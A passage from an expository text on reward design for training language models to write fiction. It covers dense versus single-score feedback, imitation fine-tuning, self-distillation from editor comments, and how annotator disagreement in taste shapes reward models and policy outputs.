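A reader who marks up the story does add information. If she marks each of its 20 sentences as good or bad, she provides up to 20 bits by the counting argument of the previous section, compared with at most one for choosing between two stories. She might mark only the clichés as bad and approve of the opening and the ending, which a single low score couldn't convey.

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) argues for marking where each fault occurs in a text and what kind it is, because annotators struggle to compare long texts reliably when each contains a mixture of faults. Cao and colleagues say that such span-level labels give better results than judgements of whole texts but are expensive to collect.

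Xiao and Zhu describe training with a reward model that scores each segment with the full text in view. The response's reward is the sum of these scores. Where human labels are scarce, they suggest having a language model rate the text up to the end of each segment. A segment's score is then how much the rating rises or falls when that segment is added. With the invented scores above, the opening gets 0.6, the middle −0.6 and the ending 0.4. The sum is again 0.4, but the ending gets twice the credit it got from the Shapley value.

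### The case for a single score

The same textbook also defends the single score. Its first argument is that a final reward already reaches every token, because training credits each step with the rewards that come after it. PPO goes further and redistributes the score, using predictions of future reward learned from earlier responses. Its one-step estimate of a token's advantage is the reward at that step plus the change in predicted future reward, which is the shaping formula with the prediction as the potential.

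The redistribution is useful only if the prediction is good. Chen and colleagues note that when it is poor, most tokens in a response get advantages of the same sign, and training hardly distinguishes between them. GRPO in its simplest form has no such prediction. Ordinary training collapsed on longer reviews, which suggests that the problem is real, although Chan and colleagues didn't search extensively for settings that might have prevented the collapse.

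The second argument, which Xiao and Zhu make about language, is that a reader can often judge a choice fully only after seeing its effect on the whole text, so frequent intermediate rewards may not mean much. They describe overall human judgements as sparse but usually very informative and accurate. For taste, "accurate" is doubtful when competent readers disagree. Even on summaries, the reward model in the SCAR experiments agreed with annotators only about 74 percent of the time. But a judgement of the whole text can account for things that judgements of its parts miss.

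### Local faults and qualities of the whole

A cliché, such as a heart that pounds like a drum, is a local fault. Cutting it would improve almost any version of the story, so a method that removes phrases and rescores the text should be able to find it. The same is true of a rude phrase in an otherwise helpful reply.

The stamped book, by contrast, is an earned ending. It works because the reader has watched the man rehearse an excuse he never gets to use. In the invented scores, the ending was worth nothing alone and 0.4 after the opening. The Shapley value splits that 0.4 equally between the opening and the ending, while scoring segment by segment gives all of it to the ending. We can't tell from the story which is right, because the value comes from how the two parts connect.

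Pacing is hard to divide among words because deleting a single word, as Chen and colleagues do, barely changes the pace of a slow middle, while blanking out whole sentences, as SCAR does, would disrupt the pace of any story. Voice runs through nearly every sentence, so giving each token an equal share of the score may be about right. SCAR can also leave part of the score at the end of the response, and leaving more there would make sense when the quality belongs to the whole text.

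None of the redistribution experiments separates the two kinds of quality. The film-review reward measured positive sentiment, which often depends on single words such as "moving", while the other tasks used an overall score for a summary or an answer. SCAR gained much less on requests than on reviews. That would fit with helpfulness depending more on the whole response, but the tasks also differed in their models, reward scales and text lengths. A direct test would be to train one reward model to detect clichés and another to judge endings, then compare a divided score with a single score under each. Dividing the score should help more with clichés.

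## Learning style from example texts and written comments

A model can learn something about writing from every token of a text, whereas dividing a score among the words of a story adds no information about writing. The text may be an author's published work, which the model imitates, or an editor's comment on a story the model wrote.

### What imitation teaches

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on one author's collected stories. The author nearly always writes "said" where the model would have written "murmured", and each occurrence makes "said" more probable. Full stops and commas are tokens too, so learning to predict them teaches the model the author's sentence lengths and rhythm. The model can also learn a habit such as ending scenes on a line of dialogue, though it gets only one example per scene.

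This training can't rank the texts the model imitates by quality. Every page counts equally, so the model learns as much from a careless paragraph in an early novel as from the best page she ever wrote. The trained model can give the probability of two different endings to the library-book story, but a higher probability only means that an ending is more typical of her writing.

Imitation can still produce writing that readers prefer. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compares human and AI imitations of 50 acclaimed authors. Each imitation was up to 450 words long. The human imitators were 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, who earned $75 per excerpt and had no deadline. The AI imitators were three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The writers and models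 worked from the same prompt, which contained 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage, taken from a passage the author had written.

The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors in the study. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe the events in each excerpt. They then trained the author's copy to write the original excerpt from its description. They left out the passages that the writing tasks were based on.

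Readers then compared a human excerpt with an AI excerpt without knowing which was which. To judge quality, they chose the better-written one. To judge style, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the closer match. The readers were the 28 writers, who served as experts but never judged their own work, and 516 college graduates recruited online. Together they made 10,920 judgements. The table gives the share that favoured the AI excerpt. For the prompted models, I converted the odds ratios reported in the paper to percentages.

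| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |

The trained writers rejected the prompted models' excerpts nearly three times out of four, while general readers slightly preferred them for quality. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI excerpts, though the trained writers preferred them on quality by a fairly small margin (95 percent confidence interval about 52 to 63 percent). Fine-tuning also improved the trained writers' judgments of the AI's style more than their judgments of its quality, as one would expect from a signal that measures closeness to an author.

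Fine-tuning improved the writing partly by removing bad habits. An AI detector flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts and 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. The more detectable a prompted excerpt was, the less the trained writers liked it, and cliché density accounted for about 16 percent of that effect. After fine-tuning, clichés no longer accounted for a measurable part of it.

Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost $25 to $276 per author, with a median of $81. The trained writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, although the AI figure excludes the work of turning raw excerpts into a book. Imitations weren't better for authors with more published text. The study paid its expert readers $7.50 per quality comparison, so $81 would have bought about eleven comparisons, or at most eleven bits of information about their taste. The same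 amount spent on fine-tuning bought about 3 million tokens of training.

These results have several limits. The prompted column covers three models and 50 authors, while the fine-tuned column covers one model and 30 authors, so the difference between them isn't purely the effect of fine-tuning. Each fine-tuned model contributed only one excerpt. The human writers were imitating other authors, which may not be what they do best. Neither the writers nor the models had to invent the events of a passage or sustain a plot over a whole book. All the readers judged the excerpts blind, so their preference might not hold if the AI-written text were labeled.

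The signal improved quality even though it can't rank texts, probably because people had done the ranking beforehand. Doctoral students in English literature selected the 50 authors, about two-thirds of whom had won a major prize. Fine-tuning on 30 randomly chosen self-published novelists would have given just as dense a signal, but would probably have taught the model to write like those novelists.

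### Human text as a yardstick

Direct imitation also needs enough text and a capable enough model. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to write the next chapter of a novel, using about 1,000 chapters from 22 recent books. Its chapters were so repetitive that human judges preferred every alternative.

Their own method uses the real chapter as a yardstick instead of as a text to copy. The policy reads a sketch of the whole story, a summary of what has happened so far, notes on the characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about this material and writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the model then computes how probable the author's real chapter is with the plan and without it. The measure is perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. A perplexity of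 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The plan's improvement is

$$I = \left[1-\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x,a)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)}\right]\times 100$$

where $y$ is the real chapter, $x$ is the story information and $a$ is the plan. If the plan lowers the perplexity from 10 to 9.85, the improvement is 1.5 percent. The reward is 0 for an improvement below 0.05 percent, 0.5 from there up to 1 percent, 0.9 between 1 and 2 percent, and 1 for anything higher. Every token of the chapter contributes to the calculation, but the policy still receives only one number for its whole plan, so this is a sparse reward made from a dense text.

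After the planner was trained with GRPO, the frozen model wrote chapters from the new plans, and people who work in creative writing compared them with other versions. The estimated chance that a judge would prefer the trained planner's chapter was 76.5 percent against the original model without a plan, 64.7 percent against the original model with its own untrained plans, and 90 percent against the fine-tuned model. The gains over the original model were largest for creativity and language, but the judges slightly preferred the original on characters.

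Each of these figures comes from about 20 comparisons, with one judge per comparison. The reward correlated only weakly with human preferences (0.33 over 60 comparisons). In early trials, judges almost always preferred the real chapter to anything the models wrote, which supports using it as the standard and also shows how far short of it the models fell.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, developed a related method, JEPO, for maths. The policy writes several lines of reasoning about a question, and each earns a reward according to how probable it makes the reference answer. For the reasoning $c_i$ and the reference answer $a^*$, the simplest version of the update is

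$$\big(\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,c_i)-v_i\big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(c_i\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,c_i)$$

where $v_i$ is the average log-probability of the reference answer after the other attempts at the same question. The part before the plus sign is an ordinary policy gradient step with the bracket as the advantage. The rest is supervised fine-tuning on the reference answer, with the model's own reasoning placed in front of it. Gurung and Lapata's method has no such supervised part, as Tang and colleagues point out, because the model that writes their chapters never changes. Applied to fiction, JEPO would therefore teach the policy the author's wording as well as how to plan.

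JEPO did about as well as reinforcement learning with an answer checker on held-out questions from a set of maths problems, although it never used the checker. On long proofs, which no simple program can check, it made the reference proofs more probable than supervised fine-tuning did, but this doesn't establish that the model's own proofs were correct. The experiments didn't include any literary writing.

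A reference text is only one of the acceptable texts. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this for maths, where a checker can accept "pi" and "3.1415926" as the same answer, while a likelihood reward favours whichever form the reference uses. They conclude that a good checker is the better choice where one exists. In fiction the problem is much larger. Suppose that in the author's ending the librarian stamps the book without looking up. A plan in which she waives the fine and asks the man what he thought of the book would make that ending less probable and could receive no reward, even if readers would have liked it more. The reward measures how well the policy predicts what this author wrote, so it is clear only in the limited way that the collected works are.

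### Turning a comment into token scores

Unlike a published story, an editor's comment can identify what is wrong with the story the policy has just written, for example "A heart that pounds like a drum is a cliché." But the comment is a sentence, and training requires a number for each token. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gets these numbers from the model itself. Its method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), works like on-policy distillation, except that the teacher is the same model with the comment added to its prompt.

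The policy first writes a story from the prompt alone. Then the comment arrives, and the program adds it to the prompt and runs the model over the same story again. The advantage of each token is again a difference in log-probability, this time between the model with the comment and the model without it:

$$A_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $f$ is the comment. If the policy originally gave "pounded" a probability of 40 percent after "his heart", and the comment reduces that to 8 percent, the advantage is −1.6. Words in the opening, which the comment doesn't concern, should keep nearly the same probabilities and get advantages close to zero. SDPO also compares the probabilities of about 100 likely alternatives at each position, so training can make "sank" more probable as well as making "pounded" less so. Over many stories, the policy should learn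 to avoid such clichés without needing the comment.

In an example from Hübotter and colleagues, a model wrote a function that returns the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The two sets of probabilities differed mainly at the few tokens where the range had to change. The feedback didn't contain a corrected program, so the model had inferred where the comment applied.

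The teacher changes as the policy does, which can make training unstable. Hübotter and colleagues reduce this instability by updating the teacher slowly or keeping it close to the original model. Without either precaution, training eventually broke down.

On recent programming problems, where the feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, SDPO raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from 27.9 to 48.8 percent. GRPO reached 41.2 percent, and SDPO needed a quarter as many responses to reach that accuracy. Science questions and tool-use tasks had no written feedback, so SDPO used a successful attempt at a question as feedback on the failed ones. On these tasks, SDPO averaged 70.2 percent and GRPO averaged 66.6 percent.

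In one test, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's token advantages over each response, which left one value per response, as in GRPO. This version did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO, so some of the gain came from having an error message and some from giving each token its own advantage. SDPO also depends on how well the model can use a comment, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter model it did worse than GRPO.

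None of these training tasks was subjective. The feedback could in principle come from an AI judge or an editor, but Hübotter and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for open-ended text. Their only result on writing comes from checking what the models forgot while learning to program. On a creative-writing benchmark scored by an AI judge, the original model got 13.7, the SDPO model 11.1 and the GRPO model 10.8. The programming feedback contained nothing about prose, so the drop doesn't show how well SDPO would learn from an editor's comments.

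### Where the strongest signals fall

*Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, found that in programming the model often doesn't find its own mistakes even when it has the feedback, though the example with *n* suggests that it can. The paper identified the position in each response where the probabilities with and without the feedback differed most. In 45 to 71 percent of cases, that position had nothing to do with the program's logic and was, for instance, in a docstring (a description of what a function does) or a code comment. The token there was the main cause of the failure in only 1.1 to 8.9 percent of cases.

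Changing that token could still help. The program was correct 13.3 percent of the time when the model with the feedback wrote the rest from that position, and 9.9 percent of the time when the researchers swapped in only its preferred token and the model without the feedback continued. A different word in an explanatory note can apparently lead to a different program. The paper suggests that this effect on later text, more than reliable correction of mistakes, may explain why SDPO can beat GRPO.

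The implications for prose are unclear. A signal that reacts to phrasing might fall on words that matter more often in stories than in code, because wording is a large part of a story's quality, while the wording of a note doesn't affect how a program runs. But a comment about clichés might mostly change the probability of some harmless word in the first line. The analysis covered only code and only the strongest signal in each response. Someone could repeat it on stories by having editors mark the words that prompted each comment and checking whether the largest advantages fall on them.

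### Reliable direction, dense size

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, found a different fault in self-distillation. They gave the teacher a verified solution to each problem and trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities without the solution. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then declined. The student also began to mention a "reference solution" that wasn't in its prompt.

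Their explanation is that seeing the solution changes the teacher's probabilities in ways the student can't predict from the question. The student can learn the teacher's average behaviour over the possible solutions, but training keeps pushing it to match the teacher's behaviour for each one, so it ends up memorising links between questions and hidden solutions. An editor's comments are also hidden from the policy when it writes, so a policy trained on them might start to write as if it were answering an editor.

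Yang and colleagues propose dividing the work between two signals. An update in the wrong direction harms the policy, so whatever decides the direction has to be reliable, even if it is sparse. The size of the update can depend on a denser signal that distinguishes between tokens. In their method, RLSD, a checked answer decides whether training makes a response more or less probable, and the teacher only adjusts by how much:

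$$\hat A_t=A\cdot\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\left(\frac{P_T(y_t)}{P_S(y_t)}\right)^{\mathrm{sign}(A)},\;0.8,\;1.2\right)$$

$P_T$ is the token's probability with the hidden information, $P_S$ is its probability without it, and the clip keeps the multiplier between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose the library-book story has an advantage of −0.6. The comment lowered the probability of "pounded" from 40 to 8 percent. Because the advantage is negative, the formula inverts the ratio to get 5, which the clip reduces to 1.2, so "pounded" receives −0.72. If the comment raised the probability of a word in the good opening from 10 to 12 percent, the multiplier would be 0.83 and that word would receive −0.5. SDPO would have given the same word a small positive advantage, but RLSD still penalises it, though less than the cliché, because the teacher can change only the size of the advantage and the score determines its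 sign.

On five visual reasoning benchmarks, the original model averaged 51.5 percent, SDPO 52.7, GRPO 53.9 and RLSD 56.2. SDPO did worse than GRPO here, unlike in Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, though here it learned from earlier successful attempts and not from written feedback. RLSD's token weights started at half strength and faded out over the first 50 of 200 steps, after which training was ordinary GRPO. If the weights account for the gain, a slight adjustment early in training was enough to produce it. All the tasks had answers that a program could check.

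### Whose style to teach

With RLSD, the sign of the advantage for a story would have to come from readers' preferences. If 130 of 200 readers prefer one library-book story to another, the sign depends on which reader the developer asks. An editor's comments could still help decide which words get most of the credit or blame.

SDPO learns from the comments, so it would pass on any disagreement between editors. Suppose one editor asks for a warm reconciliation at the library desk and another for restraint. The model writes a reconciliation 70 percent of the time with the first comment in its prompt and 10 percent with the second. If a policy is trained equally on both and the prompt doesn't identify which editor will read the story, the best it can do, by Yang and colleagues' analysis, is match the average. It would write a reconciliation in 40 percent of stories, so each editor would often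 get an ending they had argued against.

Imitation avoids such a compromise, since a developer can train on a single author. The 30 authors in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study included Lydia Davis and Salman Rushdie, and training a model on either would cost a few hundred dollars at most. Each model would learn its author's style quickly, but the developer would still have to choose between them, or choose which readers to ask. In the same study, trained writers mostly judged the prompted models' excerpts worse written than the human ones, while general readers mostly judged them better.

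## What disagreement between judges does to the reward

Suppose two annotators compare the same two library-book stories and choose different ones. One of them may have been careless and missed that a story stops mid-sentence. The prompt may have been unclear, so that one annotator took "very short story" to mean 100 words and the other 500. Or both may have read carefully and understood the prompt the same way, but one likes restrained endings and the other warm ones.

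Although the reward model receives the same data in each case, one vote for each story, the remedies differ. More annotators can outvote a careless one, and a clearer prompt can settle how long the story should be, but neither will change which ending a reader prefers.

### How often annotators disagree, and about what

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual judgements behind two datasets previously released with only one combined label per item. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, mostly to requests from real users. Four annotators compared each pair, chose a winner or a tie, and said whether the winner was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators scored each response separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between an annotator's two scores as a preference.

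"Diverging Preferences" counts a pair of responses as diverging if annotators preferred different ones, unless all the preferences were slight. About 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2 met this definition. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the items with high disagreement, so models trained on it learned from data that overstated how much the annotators agreed.

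The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and assigned causes. The table leaves out disagreements about refusals, and the columns don't add up to 100 because one disagreement can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
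| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One prompt asked for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", and annotators were split between two usable nonsense poems. Another told the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described itself as a server and the other displayed a command prompt, both reasonable interpretations of the request. The errors in the last row are mistakes in the responses that some annotators missed or minded less than others did. The researchers inferred these causes from the texts without asking the annotators, and they agreed with one another only moderately (kappa just under 0.6). Still, they attributed only a minority of the disagreement to errors, and taste would presumably account for a larger share in a dataset made up only of stories.

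If taste divides readers, ratings should fall into groups rather than scatter around a middle value. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in the same two datasets. In HelpSteer2, the helpfulness ratings formed separate clusters for 28 percent of responses, and 24 percent of responses got both low and high ratings. This is weaker evidence of divided taste than it looks, because with three to five raters, one careless rating is enough to make a gap. The correctness ratings also split just as often, although taste should matter much less there. Annotators can agree on some questions, as in MultiPref, where they were unanimous about harmlessness on 87 percent of examples.

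Dropping a few bad annotators probably wouldn't remove the errors. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared how much each annotator's ratings of possible harms varied within a theme with a random baseline for the same annotator. Most annotators were more consistent than chance. Inconsistency varied gradually from one annotator to the next, with no separate group of unreliable ones.

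It is also hard to separate errors from honest disagreement by rule. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses "disagreement" only for cases where annotators rank two responses in the same order but rate them differently, for instance when one calls the worse response "normal" and another calls it "bad". That definition is too narrow for taste, because two readers can rank two stories in opposite orders without either being wrong.

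### What a noisy verdict is worth

The cost of random error is easy to calculate in an invented case. Suppose one of two stories really is better, each is equally likely to be the better one, and an annotator picks it with probability $p$. In information theory the annotator is a noisy channel, and each verdict carries

$$1-H(p)$$

bits, where $H$ is the same entropy formula as for pass/fail scores. An annotator who is right 90 percent of the time provides about 0.53 bits per verdict. At 75 percent the figure is 0.19, and at 60 percent only 0.03. The 50,000 comparisons that could have carried 50,000 bits carry at most about 9,400 if annotators are 75 percent reliable, and about 1,450 if they are 60 percent reliable.

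Collecting several labels for each pair averages this kind of error out. If each annotator is right 75 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three is right 84 percent of the time and a majority vote of eleven 97 percent. But the same number of labels gives more information when spread over more pairs. The majority label from eleven verdicts on one pair carries about 0.8 bits, while single verdicts on eleven different pairs carry up to 2.1 bits in total. A developer who thinks all disagreement is error should therefore label more pairs once each, but will then have no way to see whether readers disagree.

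Collecting more judgments can't average out a split in taste. If 60 percent of readers prefer the restrained ending, asking 10,000 of them will measure that share to within about one percentage point but won't change it. The noisy-channel calculation also underestimates how much information these readers can provide. It assigns 0.03 bits to a verdict from a 60/40 crowd, but a reader with firm tastes gives the developer up to one bit about her own preferences. Most of that information is lost if the dataset doesn't record who made each choice.

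### Two different crowds, one score

A second invented example shows what the reward model makes of a split. Of 100 readers, 60 choose a restrained story, A, and 40 choose a warm one, B. Write $d$ for the gap between the two scores, $r_A-r_B$, and $\sigma(d)$ for the Bradley–Terry probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$. Training on all 100 votes minimises

$$-0.6\ln\sigma(d)-0.4\ln\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

The minimum is where $\sigma(d)=0.6$, so

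$$d=\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}=\ln 1.5\approx 0.41$$

If 100 readers split 60–40 in favor of the restrained story, every reader might be undecided and choose it 60 percent of the time, or 60 readers might always choose it and 40 never. The reward gap is $\ln 1.5$ in both cases. Asking everyone a second time would distinguish them, since undecided readers would repeat their own choice only 52 percent of the time, while firm readers always would. Bradley–Terry training doesn't use this information because it treats all votes as coming from the same source.

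Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but never reaches the reward model, such as the reader's identity. They prove that Bradley–Terry training with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of votes it wins against the alternatives. If the hidden context only adds random noise of the same kind to every response, as with careless errors, the standard method works because this ranking is the same as ranking by the average of people's true ratings.

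Training on comparisons can fail when people differ in how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from richer families. Most say they don't want to read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority gains slightly, while students who needed the grant lose a great deal. Similarly, 60 readers might barely prefer a restrained version of the library-book story, while 40 find it cold and unsatisfying. Their votes would show which version each reader preferred, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average rating from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also point out that giving more weight to intense preferences could be dangerous when the people who hold them are extremists. Under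 Borda count, annotators can sometimes gain by misreporting what they like.

### How a 60 percent majority becomes 98 percent of the output

A gap of 0.41 is small, and one might expect a policy trained on it to lean slightly towards restraint. How far it leans depends on the KL penalty. The policy $\pi$ tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the reference model and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof of the best solution. Differentiating with respect to the probability of one text $y$, and adding a constant $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities summing to 1, gives

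$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The constant is the same for every text, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\,e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model writes restrained endings half the time and warm endings the other half. With $\beta=0.1$, the policy's odds of writing a restrained ending are $e^{0.405/0.1} = 1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. It therefore writes restrained endings about 98 percent of the time, although 40 percent of readers prefer warm ones.

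With $\beta=1$, the odds would be 1.5 to 1, and the policy would reproduce the readers' 60/40 split. Lowering the penalty to 0.5 would raise the probability of the response most readers prefer to 69 percent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that with no penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, which is known as preference collapse.

A penalty weight of 1 isn't a safe setting either, because the result also depends on the reference model's habits. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) studies this case. If the reference model writes warm endings 99 percent of the time, the same 60/40 preference for restraint yields restrained endings in only about 1.5 percent of stories, even though the majority prefers them. The 98 percent figure also assumes that training reaches the optimum. Real training may stop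 well short of it, so how uniform trained models become has to be measured.

The calculation assumed that the reward model had learned the 60/40 split correctly. Reducing several votes to a majority label, as is common, would instead teach it that restraint always wins. Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model on majority labels from MultiPref and measured the average probability of winning it gave to the response it scored higher. This was 79 percent on pairs where annotators agreed, 80 percent where they diverged, and 82 percent where different annotators had significantly preferred opposite responses. If the reward gap between the two endings matched these probabilities, the policy in the example would almost never write a warm ending.

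Training on every individual vote lowered the model's confidence almost equally for agreed and divided pairs (67 and 66 percent), so the model had not learned which pairs divide people. An AI judge did no better, naming a winner on 74 percent of divided pairs and 73 percent of agreed ones.

### Predicting a range of scores

One remedy is a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each response. In one version, Siththaranjan and colleagues give each response an average score $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. The probability that a reader prefers A to B is then

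$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is one half at zero and approaches 1 for large values. A story that divides readers should get a large spread.

One study trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response, using data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the models which was which. The text explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the mixture, a drop that signaled the missing information about what each annotator had judged. The researchers then scored each response by the bottom percentile of its range, so that a response had to satisfy nearly everyone to score well. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, a standard reward model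 scored the harmful answer higher 25 percent of the time. With bottom-percentile scoring, a model that spread its predictions over a fixed set of scores did so 13 percent of the time, but lost 2 points of accuracy in judging helpfulness.

Such caution suits safety better than fiction. An ending that most readers love and a few hate would lose to one that nobody minds.

Detecting divided opinion on individual pairs is harder. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen pair that divided annotators as more divisive than one that didn't significantly divide them. Guessing would score 50 percent, and standard reward models scored between 40 and 49. The method from Siththaranjan and colleagues reached 55 percent on MultiPref and 57 on HelpSteer2, but it was much worse at the main task of predicting the preferred response. On MultiPref it did so only 53 percent of the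 time, compared with 66 for Bradley–Terry. An improved version, which also learned from ties and the strength of preferences, matched Bradley–Terry's 66 percent and scored 62 percent at detecting divided pairs. The best detection score was 65 percent, from a model that learned the full set of 1-to-5 ratings in HelpSteer2. That may help to filter training data in bulk, but it is far from reliable for any one pair.

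Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain part of the difficulty in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. The formula gives 60 percent when two average scores are 0.25 apart and the combined spread is 1, and also when they are 2.5 apart and the spread is 10. Comparisons alone can't distinguish these cases, so the spread a model learns from them has no definite scale.

One remedy is to ask readers two extra questions about each response, whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. The shares who say yes to each determine both the average and the spread of opinions. If 90 percent of readers find a story acceptable and 30 percent find it excellent, opinions must be fairly close together. If 70 percent find it acceptable and 50 percent find it excellent, the spread is more than three times as wide.

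The method needs extra labels, although half of them were enough to keep most of the benefit. In the experiments, the labels came from another reward model or an AI judge, which makes them cheap to collect but leaves it unclear whose disagreement the spread describes. With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, accuracy on a general benchmark rose from 72 percent for Bradley–Terry to between 78 and 82 percent. On a benchmark of human preferences, accuracy fell from 59 to 56 percent for one version of the method. Policies trained with the method were more stable than those trained on spreads learned from comparisons alone. But the researchers measured the policies' quality with another single-score reward model, so the results don't show whether the policies served readers with minority tastes any better.

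A normal distribution has only one peak, so it can't represent two camps of judges, however wide it is. Wang and colleagues avoid this limit by using a diffusion model, a small network that starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a possible score. They run it 32 times for each response, and the 32 scores can cluster around more than one value. On HelpSteer2, the predicted distributions were closer to the human helpfulness ratings than a single distribution used for every response. They had several peaks for 63 percent of the responses that got both low and high ratings, but also for 38 percent of the responses where raters nearly agreed, so the model often predicted camps where there were none.

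Wang and colleagues average the sampled scores into one number for training. A policy trained this way scored 74.8 on a chat benchmark, compared with 73.6 for one trained with an ordinary reward model built on the same language model. Subtracting a penalty for spread in the scores improved the choice among candidate responses by less than half a point.

If a reward model predicts a distribution of scores with two peaks, the developer still has to reduce it to a single reward, such as an average or a low percentile. A policy trained on that reward will again favour whichever style scores higher. But the distribution can help the developer find pairs that divide readers and leave them out of training or treat them separately.

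### Rewards for particular readers

If the disagreement comes from taste, a developer can also stop combining the readers. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a reward model built from a few shared basis rewards, with a set of weights for each annotator. The score that annotator $n$ would give a story is

$$r_n(y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{nk}V_k(y)$$

where $V_k$ is a basis reward and the weights $w_{nk}$ are positive and add up to 1. Training learns both from comparisons labelled with the annotator's identity. Suppose, for illustration, that one basis reward measured restraint and another warmth, and that a restrained story scored 2 and 0 on them. A reader with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would give it 1.8, and one with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would give it 0.4.

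The model learns what restraint and warmth look like from everyone's comparisons, so it needs only a few numbers for each new reader, which take little data to estimate. However, the developer has to know who is reading and collect some judgements from each person first. The model will also fit a reader badly if their taste isn't a mixture of the existing basis rewards. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes related models that learn a list of numbers for each annotator and use it with the text to predict that person's label. These models can also test for taste. If knowing who the annotator is improves predictions on new texts, the disagreement can't all be random error.

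If nobody recorded the annotators' identities, a developer can at least preserve the proportions of their preferences. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) replaces the single reward with a set of reward functions, chosen so that the share scoring A above B matches the share of annotators who preferred A. In the 60/40 case, three of five functions would reward restraint. The paper proves that a small set is enough for an approximate match and needs to grow only in proportion to the desired accuracy, though finding a perfect match can be computationally hard. A developer could then train one policy for each function and let readers choose among them.

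Tests of personal rewards are at an early stage. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) builds each pair of responses around a rubric for one user. Five annotators checked 2,830 of these pairs for general quality and fit with the rubric, but they were judging on behalf of someone else, which is difficult. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained reward models to predict human ratings of personalised responses. The models' predictions had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match, and strong AI judges did about as well. Even trained annotators agreed only moderately, and the paper concludes that ideally the user should be the judge.

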